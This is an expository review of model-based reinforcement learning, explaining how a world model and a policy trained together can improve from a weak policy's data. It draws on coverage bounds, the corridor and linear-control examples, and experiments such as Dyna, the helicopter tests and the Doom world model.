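# Learning a world model and a policy together when both start out poor

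## How a world model and a policy come to depend on each other

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a game-playing program or a robot's controller, learns by trial and error which actions lead to good results. After each action the environment changes and the agent receives a reward, a number that measures how good the result was for the task. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over time. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent also learns to predict what its actions will do and practises on those predictions.

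Practice inside a world model takes only computation, while real trials can be slow and expensive. Yang (2026), in *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World*, gives the example of agents that do machine-learning engineering, for which a single action may mean training a model for days. But the agent learns its world model from its own experience, and it acts badly at the start of training. If a robot has only flailed about, its data contain only flailing, and much of the research on the subject concerns whether a model fitted to such data can still teach the robot to walk.

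### Terms and the training loop

A state is the environment's situation at one moment, such as the position of the pieces on a board. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state. A weak policy earns little reward, and random play is the usual example. A transition is one recorded step, made up of a state s, an action a, the next state s′ and the reward r.

A world model is a learned predictor that takes a state and an action and returns the next state, and often the reward as well. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites an early version by Jürgen Schmidhuber, who gave a controller an extra module that learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. The term has since spread to systems that take no action as input, such as video generators. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) explains that these systems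 average over the behaviour in their data, which limits their use for planning. To choose between left and right, an agent needs a model that can predict the result of each.

A rollout is a sequence of steps, either real ones that the agent takes in the environment or imagined ones that the world model generates. In an imagined rollout, the policy picks an action, the model predicts the next state, and the process repeats from that state. The number of steps in an imagined rollout is its horizon. The critic, or value function, is a learned estimate of the reward still to come from a state if the agent keeps following its current policy. The agent can use it to judge an action by looking one step ahead and adding the immediate reward to the critic's estimate for the next state.

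Training then runs as a loop:

1. The agent acts in the environment under its current policy, which on the first pass is often random.
2. It stores every transition.
3. It fits the world model to the stored transitions, so that the predicted next states and rewards match the recorded ones.
4. It improves the policy on the model, by generating imagined rollouts and shifting the policy towards the actions that led to more predicted reward. Some methods keep no separate policy and search the model for a good plan before each move.
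5. It goes back to the first step with the new policy.

Designers differ on how tightly to couple the third and fourth steps. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) distinguishes joint training, which updates the model and policy together on one combined objective, from staged training, which alternates between them and is often more stable.

### From dual control to Dyna

Control engineers faced this problem decades before the current wave of world models. Feldbaum (1960), in *Dual control theory. I*, introduced the idea of dual control, in which a controller that does not yet know its system must both steer it and learn about it. *Adaptive Control*, a set of lecture slides by Bernhardsson and Åström, describes this as "directing as well as investigating". The simpler and more common approach is certainty equivalence, in which the engineer estimates the system from data and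 then controls it as if the estimate were true. Campi and Kumar (1998), in *Adaptive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, grant that this makes the design much easier because it separates estimation from control. But they warn that such controllers run into an identifiability problem, because the data they generate may not distinguish the true system from other candidates.

Practitioners got around much of this by collecting more data. In *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2012) describe how engineers collect a first batch, fit a model, derive a controller and test it on the real system. If it performs badly, they collect again with different sampling, and repeat until it works. Atkeson and Schaal (1997) and Abbeel and Ng (2005) took the first batch from an expert's demonstrations and every later batch from the best controller under the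 current model. The repetition is necessary because a new controller visits new states. In Ross and Bagnell's simulated helicopter example, a model fitted to flights near the desired path can be accurate there and still produce a controller that drifts off the path, into states where the model is bad.

The computer scientist Richard Sutton combined the pieces in 1990 and 1991 in a family of programs named Dyna. His paper *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* describes a single loop in which the program decides, on each pass, whether the next step will be real or hypothetical. It then picks an action and gets the result from the world if the step is real, or from the world model if it is hypothetical. Both kinds of step update the critic and the policy in the same way, but only a real step updates the world model.

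Sutton tested the loop on a maze, a grid of 6 by 9 cells with some cells blocked and a reward only at the goal. With no hypothetical steps, the program improved slowly over many trips from start to goal. With 100 hypothetical steps for each real one, it was generally following the shortest path by the fourth trip. The textbook chapter *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods*, by Sutton and Andrew Barto, reports a similar experiment. The first trip took about 1,700 steps whether or not the agent planned, because it had no reward to plan with until it reached the goal. Agents without planning took about 25 trips to reach near-optimal behaviour, while agents with 50 planning steps per real step took three, including the first. The task was easy, however, because the maze was small and deterministic, the model was a table of past results, and the planner used it only for actions that the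 agent had already taken.

### Two meanings of "good data"

The policy can improve only as far as the model is right about the actions the policy considers. The model is right only where it has data, and the policy generates that data. According to *Planning with Exploration* (2020), this circular dependence is a trap because a policy that settles on a poor solution will produce only "suboptimal samples", which do not substantially improve either the model or the policy.

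That description mixes two different claims: that the model needs data from a policy that earns high reward, and that it needs data covering the states and actions the planner will query. If the model needs high-reward data, a weak policy can't supply it by definition, and the loop could hardly start. If it needs coverage, a weak policy may or may not provide it, depending on which states it visits and which actions it tries.

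The argument for coverage is that the model learns to predict s′ and r from s and a, and the outcome of an action does not depend on why the agent took it. A clumsy agent's step is therefore as good a measurement as an expert's. High reward matters indirectly, because a better policy reaches states that a worse one never sees, such as the later levels of a game, and the planner will eventually need predictions there. Expert data also have gaps. An expert pilot seldom gets into trouble, so the data contain few recoveries, and a model fitted to them has little information about what happens when a learned controller first goes wrong. The trapped agent in *Planning with Exploration* is therefore better described as stalled by repetition than by low reward, because a settled policy keeps visiting the same states and its new data add little to the old.

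### A corridor with eleven cells

In a simple example, an agent moves along a corridor of cells numbered 0 to 10. It starts in cell 0 and earns a reward on reaching cell 10. It can step left or right, and stepping left in cell 0 changes nothing. Its first policy chooses left or right with equal probability at every step.

Let T(k) be the average number of steps the agent takes to first reach cell k+1 from cell k. From cell 0, half of the flips succeed, so T(0) = 2. From any later cell, the agent steps right to k+1 half the time. Otherwise it steps left and has to return from k−1 to k before trying again, so T(k) = 1 + ½[T(k−1) + T(k)], which simplifies to T(k) = T(k−1) + 2. The ten advances therefore take 2, 4, 6, ..., 20 steps on average, or 110 in total.

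The policy takes eleven times as many steps as necessary, but one successful crossing gives a planner all the data it needs. To reach cell 10, the agent must step right at least once from each of the cells 0 to 9, so the record contains all ten of those transitions. A planner that works back from the goal through the record finds the 10-step route. Imitating the data would at best reproduce the policy's coin flips.

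However, the agent takes on average 20 of its 110 steps from cell 0 and only two from cell 9. If the results of steps were noisy, the model would have enough data to predict them well near the start but not near the goal.

How far a weak policy gets also depends on the environment. Suppose that every step left sends the agent back to cell 0. It now needs ten consecutive steps right to reach the goal, which takes 2,046 steps on average. If the goal were 30 steps away, the agent would need an average of 930 steps in the ordinary corridor and about two billion in this one. The policy is the same coin flip in both corridors, but in the second it would in practice never record the cells near the goal.

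If the original corridor also had a third action, a jump, which the first policy never tried, a table would have no entry for it. But a neural network returns a prediction for any input, and the planner would treat its prediction for the jump like any other.

Suppose the model wrongly predicts that jumping from cell 3 reaches the goal. The best plan under the model is then to take three steps right and jump, which takes four steps instead of the ten needed to walk. The agent follows this plan, but the jump leaves it in cell 3. The agent records this, the next fit removes the error, and the plan reverts to walking, so the mistake wastes one step.

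Suppose instead that jumping from cell 3 does reach the goal, but the model predicts that it does nothing. The best plan under the model is to walk all ten steps. Each crossing adds ten more accurate transitions to the record, none of them a jump, so the agent keeps walking for as long as training lasts. Checking the models against the recorded data would expose neither mistake, because both models fit those data perfectly.

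### Why the loop corrects optimism and leaves pessimism alone

The corridor is an instance of something more general. Write V(π) for the reward that a policy π really earns and V̂(π) for the reward that the model predicts for it. Suppose training has settled: the planner has found the policy π̂ that scores highest on the model, the agent keeps following it, and the model has come to predict its results correctly, so that V̂(π̂) = V(π̂). Let π* be the policy that is really best. Then

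V̂(π*) ≤ V̂(π̂) = V(π̂) ≤ V(π*).

The first inequality holds because π̂ is the best policy on the model, and the last because π* is the best in reality. If the agent has settled on a policy worse than π*, the model must underestimate the reward of π*. It cannot overestimate the reward of the policy the agent follows, because the real reward would fall short of the prediction and the next fit would lower the prediction. The model may still overestimate the reward of a policy that it predicts will do worse than π̂, but that error does no harm.

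The identifiability problem that Campi and Kumar describe has the same structure, and a small linear system shows it exactly. Let x be the distance from a target and u the correction the controller applies, and let the next distance be ax + bu plus noise, with a and b both equal to 1. The cost of each step is x² + u², and the best rule is about u = −0.62x. Suppose the controller has settled on u = −0.5x. In the recorded data, x then halves at each step, apart from noise. A false model with a = 0.8 and b = 0.6 predicts the same halving, since 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5. The rule u = −0.5x is also optimal for that false model, so a certainty-equivalent controller has no reason to change it. Its long-run cost is only about 3% above the optimum, but a controller stuck at u = −0.2x, with a false model that puts b near 0.09, has a long-run cost 79% above it. Both false models underestimate b, the effect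 of a correction.

Bittanti and Campi (2006), in *Adaptive Control of Linear Time Invariant Systems*, describe two remedies. Engineers can inject probing signals, small disturbances that make the data informative, or they can bias the estimate towards models with a low achievable cost, a principle the paper calls "Bet on the Best". Faradonbeh, Tewari and Michailidis (2020) equate the second remedy with optimism in the face of uncertainty, the more familiar name in machine learning. The bias replaces a lasting pessimistic error with an optimistic one that a trial removes. In the corridor, the agent would assume that an untried jump reaches the goal. It would waste one jump in each of cells 0, 1 and 2, then find the real shortcut in cell 3.

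Sutton's Dyna experiments tested both kinds of error by changing the maze during training. In one, Sutton closed a short path after 1,000 steps and opened a longer one, which made the model too optimistic. Two versions of the program that learned a value for each action found the new route after about 800 steps. A third, which stored its policy separately from its critic, earned almost nothing for the remaining 2,000 steps, probably because its policy had become so fixed that correcting the model was not enough to change it. In the other experiment, Sutton opened a shortcut after 3,000 steps and left the old path alone, which made the model too pessimistic. The only program that found the shortcut added a bonus to the reward for each action, proportional to the square root of the time since the agent had last tried that action there. According to the textbook chapter, more planning without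 the bonus made the discovery less likely, because every planning step confirmed the old route. However, the program with the bonus earned slightly less while the maze stayed the same, because it kept re-testing old actions.

Optimistic errors get corrected only if the agent can try the actions the model overrates and observe the results. *Physical AI* (2026) uses new data to distinguish continual improvement from repeated fitting of a fixed corpus. An agent trained only on a fixed set of recordings never tries the jump from cell 3 during training, so if the model overrates that jump, the finished policy keeps the error. In that setting, a model that errs toward pessimism is safer. Trials can also be too damaging to serve as corrections, since a robot that tests a false prediction about a staircase may be too damaged to test another.

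The number of errors matters as well. A planner looks for the highest predicted reward, so it tends to choose actions whose reward the model overestimates. Researchers call this model exploitation. If each cell of a corridor had a thousand untried actions and the model wrongly predicted that each was a shortcut, the planner could try all thousand in a single cell before it went back to walking. Zhu makes the related point that policies trained on simulated experience depend on the model's accuracy outside its training data, where a weak policy's data gives the model the least information.

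## Guarantees for a model learned from a poor policy's data

Several groups have proved bounds on how much reward an agent can lose by training its policy on an imperfect model. Most of these bounds depend on how well the data cover the states and actions that matter. They usually don't depend on how much reward the data-collecting policy earned.

### Fitting the model once

Ross and Bagnell begin with a simple procedure they call Batch. An engineer picks an exploration distribution, a source of states and actions to try on the real system. It could be an expert's flights, random actions, or an existing policy the engineer wants to improve. The engineer draws state-action pairs from this source, records the next state after each one, fits a model to this data, and computes the best policy on that model. The engineer collects no more data after that.

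Let π̂ be the resulting policy and π′ any policy to compare it with. With V for real reward and V̂ for predicted reward, as before, the amount by which π̂ falls short of π′ splits into three parts:

V(π′) − V(π̂) = [V(π′) − V̂(π′)] + [V̂(π′) − V̂(π̂)] + [V̂(π̂) − V(π̂)].

The middle part is at most the planner's error, which is zero if π̂ is the best policy on the model. The other two parts are the model's errors about π′ and π̂.

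A standard result, the simulation lemma, limits those errors. The error in a policy's predicted total reward is at most K/2 times the model's average one-step error over the steps the policy really takes. Here K = γR/(1 − γ)², where R is the range of the reward on a single step. The discount factor γ is a number slightly below 1, and a reward is multiplied by γ for each step of delay. Ross and Bagnell calculate the one-step error for a state and action by adding up the absolute differences between the real and predicted probabilities of every possible next state. The total is 0 for a perfect prediction and 2 for one that gives probability only to states that cannot follow. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) credits Lobel and Parr (2024) with an optimally tight version of the lemma.

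The engineer knows the model's error on the exploration data, but the lemma needs its error on the steps of π̂ and π′. The mismatch factor connects the two. For a policy π, it is the largest ratio, over all states and actions, between how often π visits a pair and how often the exploration distribution supplies it. If the data contain some pair 1% of the time and the policy visits it 5% of the time, the factor c(π) is at least 5. The model's error along a policy's steps is at most c(π) times its average error ε on the data, so

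V(π̂) ≥ V(π′) − (planner's error) − ½[c(π̂) + c(π′)] K ε.

The bound is tight, since Ross and Bagnell can construct examples in which the loss is exactly this large.

Suppose 0.1% of the data come from some region, and the model has an error of 1 there and no error anywhere else. Its average error on the data is only 0.001. Model exploitation makes the new policy likely to visit such a region much more often. If the policy spends 20% of its time there, the model's average error under it is 0.2, and its mismatch factor is 200. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, K is 90 and no policy can earn more than 10 in total. If c(π′) is 2, the bound allows a loss of ½ × 202 × 90 × 0.001, or about 9.1, which is nearly all a policy can earn.

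Ross and Bagnell regard c(π′) as unavoidable, because no method can guarantee matching a good policy from data that hardly cover the places where that policy spends most of its time. The factor c(π̂), however, is large only because the engineer stopped collecting data before finding out where π̂ would go. The engineer can't know π̂ in advance, so the data for Batch have to cover every policy it might produce. Sampling all states and actions equally is often the best way to do this, but the mismatch factors can then grow as large as the number of state-action pairs.

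Equal sampling also requires a way to put the system into any state. With that access, no policy is needed to collect the data, so the number of samples required doesn't depend on one. According to *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), fitting a model and planning on it yields a policy within ε of the best after about SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples, for S states, A actions and discount factor γ, and no method can do substantially better. For 100 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.9, that is around 400,000 samples to come within 1 of the best total discounted reward, ignoring constants and logarithms.

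An engineer has no such access to a helicopter in flight. If the engineer can only start it in the usual way and run an existing policy, the resulting π̂ may visit states the existing policy never reaches. The factor is then infinite, and π̂ can be arbitrarily worse than the existing policy. So fitting a model once to a weak policy's data and then planning on that model isn't guaranteed to produce a policy even as good as the weak one.

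The error measure in these bounds is also stricter than necessary, since it counts every misprediction, whether or not it affects the reward. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, give the example of a television showing static in the background. A model that ignores the static has a large prediction error but still gets the value of every policy right. *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (2026) therefore measures the model's error by how much it changes the expected reward after the next step. This makes the bounds less pessimistic, but the error still has to be small in the states the new policy visits.

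### Adding data from the current policy

Ross and Bagnell remove the avoidable factor by collecting data from the policies that the model produces. Their algorithm adapts DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which Ross and others had designed for imitating experts. It repeats four steps:

1. Compute a policy on the current model.
2. Collect a batch of real transitions. For each one, flip a coin. On heads, draw a state and action from the exploration distribution. On tails, run the current policy from the start, stop with probability 1 − γ at each step, and keep the last transition.
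3. Add the batch to all the earlier data.
4. Fit the model again.

The guarantee for the best policy in the resulting sequence is

V(π̂) ≥ V(π′) − (planner's average error) − c(π′) K ε̄,

where ε̄ is the average error of the successive models, each tested on the batch that its own policy helped to collect. To see where c(π̂) went, let E₁ be a model's error on the exploration half of the batch and E₂ its error on the current policy's half. By the simulation lemma, the loss from model error is at most ½K[E₂ + c(π′)E₁]. A mismatch factor is never below 1, so this is at most ½K c(π′)[E₂ + E₁], and the average error over the whole batch is ½(E₁ + E₂). In the numerical example, an average error of 0.001 now limits the loss to 2 × 90 × 0.001 = 0.18.

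An average error of 0.001 is harder to reach, though. If the model is wrong by 1 in a region where the current policy spends 20% of its time, the average error on the mixed batch is at least 0.1, which the engineer can see. Ross and Bagnell say that either their algorithm finds a good policy, or no model of the chosen type fits the combined data well and the engineer needs a richer type. Batch, by contrast, can produce a model that fits its data well and still yields a bad policy.

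Each model has to predict a batch of data from a policy that didn't exist when the engineer fitted the model. The proof handles this with no-regret learning, a family of methods whose average loss over a sequence of batches approaches that of the best single model chosen in hindsight. For many types of model, refitting to all the data so far is such a method, and the gap in average loss typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N after N rounds. The proof holds even if no model of the chosen type matches the real system exactly. The guarantee applies to the best policy in the sequence or to one picked at random. It applies to the last policy only if the policies converge, although the last policy often does equally well.

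The exploration half matters as much as the current policy's half. Abbeel and Ng used the expert's data only in the first round, so its share of the total shrinks with every new batch. If the exploration share is α, with α at most one half, the same derivation replaces the factor c(π′) with c(π′)/(2α). Any constant share therefore gives a guarantee of the same form, but a 10% share makes the bound five times looser, and a share that has shrunk to 1% makes it fifty times looser.

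The harm comes from models that are too simple for the real system. Suppose a model uses a single number for how far a push moves a cart, but the true distance is 1 metre on carpet and 2 metres on tile. The exploration data come from the tile, while the current policy stays on the carpet. If each source provides half the data, a least-squares fit gives 1.5 metres. If exploration data make up 1%, the fit gives 1.01 metres, so the planner underrates every route across the tile and the cart stays on the carpet. A model with a separate number for each surface would not have this problem.

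A related loss of coverage occurs without a world model in reinforcement learning for language models. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) describes how some training methods make a model lose coverage of good responses that the base model it started from could produce, and calls this coverage collapse. The paper looks for methods that avoid the collapse without drawing fresh samples from the base model, whereas Ross and Bagnell's algorithm keeps drawing samples from the original source.

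Ross and Bagnell also say that the policy being improved can itself supply the exploration distribution, perhaps with some randomness added to its actions. That policy's mismatch factor is 1, so the guarantee limits how far the new policy can fall below it. If the model is accurate enough, the new policy must also come close to any better policy that visits roughly the same states and actions. The possible improvement depends on the environment. In the eleven-cell corridor, the direct route has a mismatch factor of 11 relative to the coin-flipping policy. The factor rises to about 205 if every step left sends the agent back to the start, and to about 72 million if the goal is also 30 steps away. A weak policy's data can therefore support a large improvement when the policy at least sometimes does each thing a good policy would do.

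### The helicopter tests

Ross and Bagnell tested the algorithm on Abbeel and Ng's helicopter simulator, which has 21 state variables and 4 control inputs. The tasks were to hover and to fly a "nose-in funnel", four circles around a vertical axis with the nose pointing at the axis. They ran the hover task with random disturbances and either no delay or a one-step delay. The delayed version tests the theory's weak assumptions, because a model that uses only the current state can't represent a delay.

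The experiments used three exploration distributions. One added small random noise to the states and actions along the desired flight path, another came from an expert controller, and the third came from the same expert with noise added to its controls. For hovering, every method collected 100 transitions per iteration, over 50 iterations without the delay and 100 with it. For the funnel, every method collected 500 per iteration over 100 iterations. Each curve is the average of 20 runs with different random seeds.

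The iterative algorithm beat Batch on every task with every exploration distribution. It performed well with all of them, while Batch hovered well with only one in each setting. Abbeel and Ng's method improved on its first policy and then levelled off, which Ross and Bagnell attribute to the lack of expert data after the first iteration. For hovering, they also tried a method that estimates policy improvements without a model. It made only small gains with 100 transitions per iteration, and with 500 it still performed poorly after 100 iterations.

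The iterative algorithm eventually hovered better than the expert. The expert relied on a linear approximation of the simulator around the hover point, but disturbances kept pushing it away from that point. The algorithm fitted its linear model to the states that its own policies visited, so its approximation was better in those states.

The experiment isolates the effect of each kind of data, since Batch lacks data from the current policy and Abbeel and Ng's method lacks continuing exploration data. Some of the data came from weak policies, because the controller computed from the initial model couldn't fly the funnel, but none of the exploration data did. Two of the exploration distributions came from an expert that Ross and Bagnell computed from the true simulator, and the third required them to know the desired flight path and place the helicopter at points near it. The results are strong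 evidence for mixing the two kinds of data, but they don't show how a learner that starts with a poor policy would obtain a useful exploration distribution.

### Optimism about untried actions

In another line of theory, the agent gets the coverage it needs by exploring. The best-known algorithms are E3, by Kearns and Singh (2002), and R-max, by Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002). Both keep a table of results and call a state known once the agent has tried every action there at least m times. R-max plans with a model that is accurate for known states and optimistically assumes that unknown states give the highest possible reward forever. E3 instead plans either to collect reward within the known states or to reach an unknown one.

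In R-max, the best policy on this model either stays among known states, where its predicted reward is about right, or has a good chance of reaching an unknown one. If it stays, it is close to the best policy overall, because the model overestimates everything else. If it reaches an unknown state, the agent tries an action it has tried fewer than m times there. With 100 states, 4 actions and m = 50, this can happen at most 20,000 times before every state is known.

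Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, separate exploration from reward altogether. Their agent first explores with no reward at all. It then receives one or more reward functions and must compute a good policy for each without collecting more data. The exploration works as follows:

1. For each state and each step of an episode, invent a reward that pays 1 for being in that state at that step and 0 otherwise.
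2. Run a standard learning algorithm on the invented reward, and keep the policies that it produces. These are good at reaching that state.
3. Change each of them to choose a random action on arrival.
4. Collect the final data by repeatedly picking one of the stored policies at random and running it.

The model is then a table of how often each next state followed each state and action.

Jin and colleagues prove that these data have a mismatch factor of at most 2SAH relative to any policy, where H is the number of steps in an episode. The bound excludes states that no policy reaches with more than a tiny probability, because such states can hardly affect the total reward. For S = 100 states, A = 4 actions and H = 20 steps, the bound is 16,000. This is large, but the bound doesn't grow exponentially with the distance to the goal, as the mismatch factor does for random play in the corridor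 that sends the agent back to the start.

Jin and colleagues' method needs on the order of S²AH⁵/ε² episodes to get within ε of the best policy for every reward function. They also show that any method needs at least about S²AH²/ε² episodes. Learning for a single reward that the agent knows in advance takes about S times fewer. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) improves on the S²AH⁵/ε² count with a simpler algorithm that explores to reduce the error in the predicted value of every policy.

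These results answer the report's central question most directly, because the data-collecting policies pursue no task reward and the model still suffices for near-optimal planning. However, the environment must have few enough states that the agent can list them and return to each many times, and the agent must survive whatever it tries. A robot with a camera almost never sees exactly the same image twice, so a simple table that treats each image as a separate state would leave every state unknown. Jin and colleagues leave the extension to neural networks and other approximate models for future work.

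In Ross and Bagnell's comparison for finite problems, their algorithm needs fewer samples than R-max by a factor of about R/(ε(1 − γ)²). But their count assumes that a good exploration distribution is already available, while R-max has to find the states worth visiting itself.

### Linear systems, where random noise is enough

Control engineers often work with systems in which the next state is Ax + Bu plus noise, where x lists the state variables, u lists the controls, and A and B are fixed matrices. When the cost is quadratic in x and u, controlling such a system is called the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) problem. Simchowitz and Foster (2020), in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR*, study an agent that faces this problem without knowing A and B. They measure its regret, the extra cost over T steps compared with the best fixed linear rule.

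Their algorithm is a version of certainty equivalence. It starts with a given controller and works in phases, each twice as long as the one before. After a cautious initial period, it updates its estimates of A and B at the start of each phase and adds a little random noise to every control. The regret grows in proportion to √T, so running for four times as many steps halves the extra cost per step. Simchowitz and Foster prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate.

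The noise is needed to resolve the identifiability problem from the previous section. If the agent always applies u = kx, the model (A − Δk, B + Δ) predicts the same data as (A, B) for any Δ. The false model with a = 0.8 and b = 0.6 corresponds to Δ = −0.4 and k = −0.5. Random noise in the controls distinguishes this model from the true system because the model predicts only 60% of the noise's actual effect on the state.

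More noise gives a better model but worse control while it lasts. With one state variable and one control, noise of variance σ² over a phase of τ steps causes a performance loss of about τσ², and the remaining error in the model causes a loss of about 1/σ², ignoring constants. The sum is smallest when σ² = 1/√τ. In a phase of 10,000 steps, the best noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the total loss is about 200, or 0.02 per step. In a phase of a million steps, the loss falls to about 0.002 per step.

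Random noise works here and fails in the harsher corridor for two reasons. First, A and B are the same everywhere, so a small push near the target also shows how large corrections work far from it. Second, once the estimates are close, the controller's extra cost grows only with the square of their error, so an error of 0.1 adds about 0.01 times a constant. Neither property holds in a general environment, where a small mistake can send the agent to a place it has no data about.

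The theorem assumes that the dynamics are linear, the disturbances are Gaussian, and the agent knows the cost function. It also assumes that the first controller is stabilising, meaning that the effects of a disturbance die out under it. A stabilising controller is the main thing a beginner may lack. Doing nothing is enough for a system that settles by itself, but a helicopter needs a controller that can already keep it in the air. The first controller can be poor as long as it is stabilising, since its cost affects only terms that matter less as T grows. In the one-dimensional system of the previous section, the sluggish rule u = −0.2x would be good enough, although its cost is 79% higher than that of the best rule.

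### Model and policy as two players

Rajeswaran, Mordatch and Kumar (2020), in *A Game Theoretic Framework for Model Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe the training loop as a game. One player chooses the policy with the highest reward on the current model. The other chooses the model with the lowest error on the data that the current policy collects. The game is at an equilibrium when neither player can do better by changing its own choice alone. At an approximate equilibrium, the policy falls short of the best policy π* by at most an amount of order

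(planner's error) + √ε/(1 − γ)² + D/(1 − γ),

where ε is the model's error on the policy's own data, measured by the usual training loss. D is the difference between the states and actions that π* would visit in reality and those it would visit in the model.

More computation reduces the planner's error and more data reduce ε, but nothing in the game reduces D. An agent that only walks the corridor and never tries the useful jump is at an equilibrium, because its model fits its data perfectly and its policy is the best one on that model. Rajeswaran and colleagues attribute D to the exploration problem and call it unavoidable when the goal is the best policy overall. They suggest starting episodes from a wide range of states where possible, which again requires some control over where the agent begins.

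*Dual-Frontier* (2026) gives a small example of the same failure. An agent's model predicts that all three actions available in the starting state lead to a dead end. Its planner compares only two of them and takes one that does lead there, so the model has zero error on everything the agent experiences. A better action exists, but the agent would not find it however many episodes it repeated. Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, proves a related result for learners that only watch recorded behaviour. In a family of environments with two actions, every such learner does worse than the best policy in at least one environment, even with unlimited recordings. A single informative trial of an action can remove this shortfall entirely.

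A model that is accurate only where the policy goes does have advantages. Rajeswaran and colleagues point out that a robot learning to walk doesn't need accurate predictions of all the ways it could fall and crash. *General agents contain world models* (2025) similarly concludes from theory that agents that succeed less often, or pursue only short-term goals, need only a sparse model of the more common transitions, while higher success rates and longer goals require a more detailed one. An agent can therefore start with a rough local model and refine it as it improves. It is still an open question whether the states a better policy would visit are close enough to the ones the agent already knows.

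The game also explains why the order and size of the updates matter. If both players respond fully to each other at the same time, a large policy change makes the model's data out of date, and a large model change misleads the policy. Rajeswaran and colleagues recommend that one player move slowly while the other adapts fully. When the policy leads, the agent fits the model closely to the current policy's data and then changes the policy a little. When the model leads, the agent computes the best policy on the current model and then updates the model cautiously, in practice by training on all the data so far. The model-led version is close to Ross and Bagnell's algorithm without the exploration half of its data.

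They compared these methods on four simulated robot tasks, including turning a pen in a 24-joint hand, with five random seeds per method. The policy-led and model-led versions both learned all the tasks efficiently, and the policy-led version was faster. Small simultaneous updates to the model and policy eventually reached nearly 100% success but took much longer, and fully optimizing both at once made no consistent progress. When they changed the length of a robot arm's forearm during training, the policy-led version recovered faster because it discarded outdated data sooner. When they moved the targets, the model-led version recovered faster because its model was accurate over a wider area. The implementations also trained several models at once and rewarded varied actions, so some of their success may come from exploration that the theorem doesn't include.

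### One objective, or an opponent that looks for errors

*Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) trains the model and the policy on the same objective, whereas most methods train the model for accuracy and the policy for reward. It replaces the reward on each imagined step with 1 − γ times the logarithm of the original reward, plus log(p/q) and a constant, where p is the real probability of the predicted next state and q is the model's probability. The policy therefore loses reward whenever it relies on transitions that the model makes more likely than they are. For any model and any policy, the expected total of the new reward on the model is at most the logarithm of the real expected reward. Increasing this total therefore raises a lower bound on real performance, although the bound may be well below the real performance.

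The best model under this objective is optimistic by design. Suppose a policy leads to a total reward of 1 or 3 with equal probability. The model weights each outcome by its reward, so it gives them probabilities of ¼ and ¾ and predicts an average of 2.5, while the real average is 2. The log(p/q) term corrects for this exaggeration. Unlike R-max, the ideal model raises the probability of good outcomes but gives none to outcomes that can't happen. It would predict that an untried jump might reach the goal only if the jump sometimes does.

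The guarantee requires positive rewards, so a task with zero reward until the agent succeeds doesn't qualify without modification. It also requires the real probability p, which the agent doesn't know, so Eysenbach and colleagues estimate the ratio p/q with a classifier, a network trained to tell real transitions from the model's. The theorem holds only if the classifier is ideal. For an action the agent has never tried, the classifier has no real examples to learn from, so an agent that is just starting lacks this correction where the model is least reliable. Their implementation departs from the theory in several ways, but it matched earlier model-based methods and did better on some tasks where exploration is hard.

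Dann and colleagues make the players compete. The policy player looks for the policy whose real and predicted rewards differ most, and the model player tries to make that difference small. If the model player succeeded, no policy could exploit the model. Their bound contains a coverage constant that works like the mismatch factor, except that it must hold for all the policies of interest at once. They call this a "chicken-and-egg problem" because the engineer needs data from the policies that might exploit the model before knowing which policies those are.

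They train a policy whose reward is the model's one-step error. They prove that the highest total error such a policy can collect limits the gap between real and predicted reward for every policy. The agent gathers data where this policy goes, improves the model there, and trains the error-seeking policy again. They prove that this process converges. In simple two-dimensional simulations, it reduced prediction error in the important regions by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2, and policies trained only on the model came close to the best real performance.

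The error-seeking policy has to act in the real environment, whose dynamics the agent doesn't yet know. Finding the best such policy is itself a reinforcement learning problem, so an agent that can't yet reach a distant region can't find the model's errors there. A physical robot using this method also has to deliberately go where the model's predictions are worst.

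## Experiments that vary who collects the data

The bounds in the previous section depend on coverage, so they predict that a weak policy's data can train a useful model if the policy visits enough of the environment. Experimenters can test this by training the same model design on data from different collectors and comparing the results.

### A model learned from random play

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, started with data from a random policy, which is about the weakest collector possible. One of their tasks was a level of the shooting game Doom in which the agent has to dodge fireballs that monsters shoot from across a room. They recorded 10,000 rollouts of random play, then trained one network to compress each image into a short list of numbers and another to predict the next list from the current one and the action. They trained a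 small controller entirely inside this predictor and moved it to the real game. There it survived about 1,100 steps on average, compared with about 210 for random play. According to the longer version of the paper, *World Models*, an agent solves the task if it averages more than 750 steps over 100 attempts.

A policy trained using a model learned from random data therefore survived about five times as long as the random policy that collected the data. But this task suits random data collection. The monsters shoot no matter what the agent does, so a random player encounters many fireballs and records both dodges and hits.

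Ha and Schmidhuber expected that in harder tasks, an agent could reach some regions only after it had learned something. For those tasks they proposed collecting data repeatedly with the current controller, much as control engineers did, until the agent solves the task. Their own experiments needed only one pass. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* points out another drawback of training the parts one after the other, that the compression network can't adapt to what the task turns out to require.

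### Why expert data can teach a model to ignore actions

*Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization* (Bateman, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a weakness of expert data for models that generate video of a robot's future from commanded actions. Although an expert reaches the states that matter, a model that has seen only successful demonstrations tends to generate a success whatever the command.

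In the eleven-cell corridor, for example, suppose an expert steps right 99% of the time and left 1% of the time. A model that uses the action can predict every step perfectly, but a model that ignores the action and gives "right" a probability of 99% has an average prediction loss of only 0.08 bits per step. Making the model respond to the action therefore lowers the loss very little. With data from the coin-flipping policy, ignoring the action adds a full bit to the loss per step, about twelve times as much.

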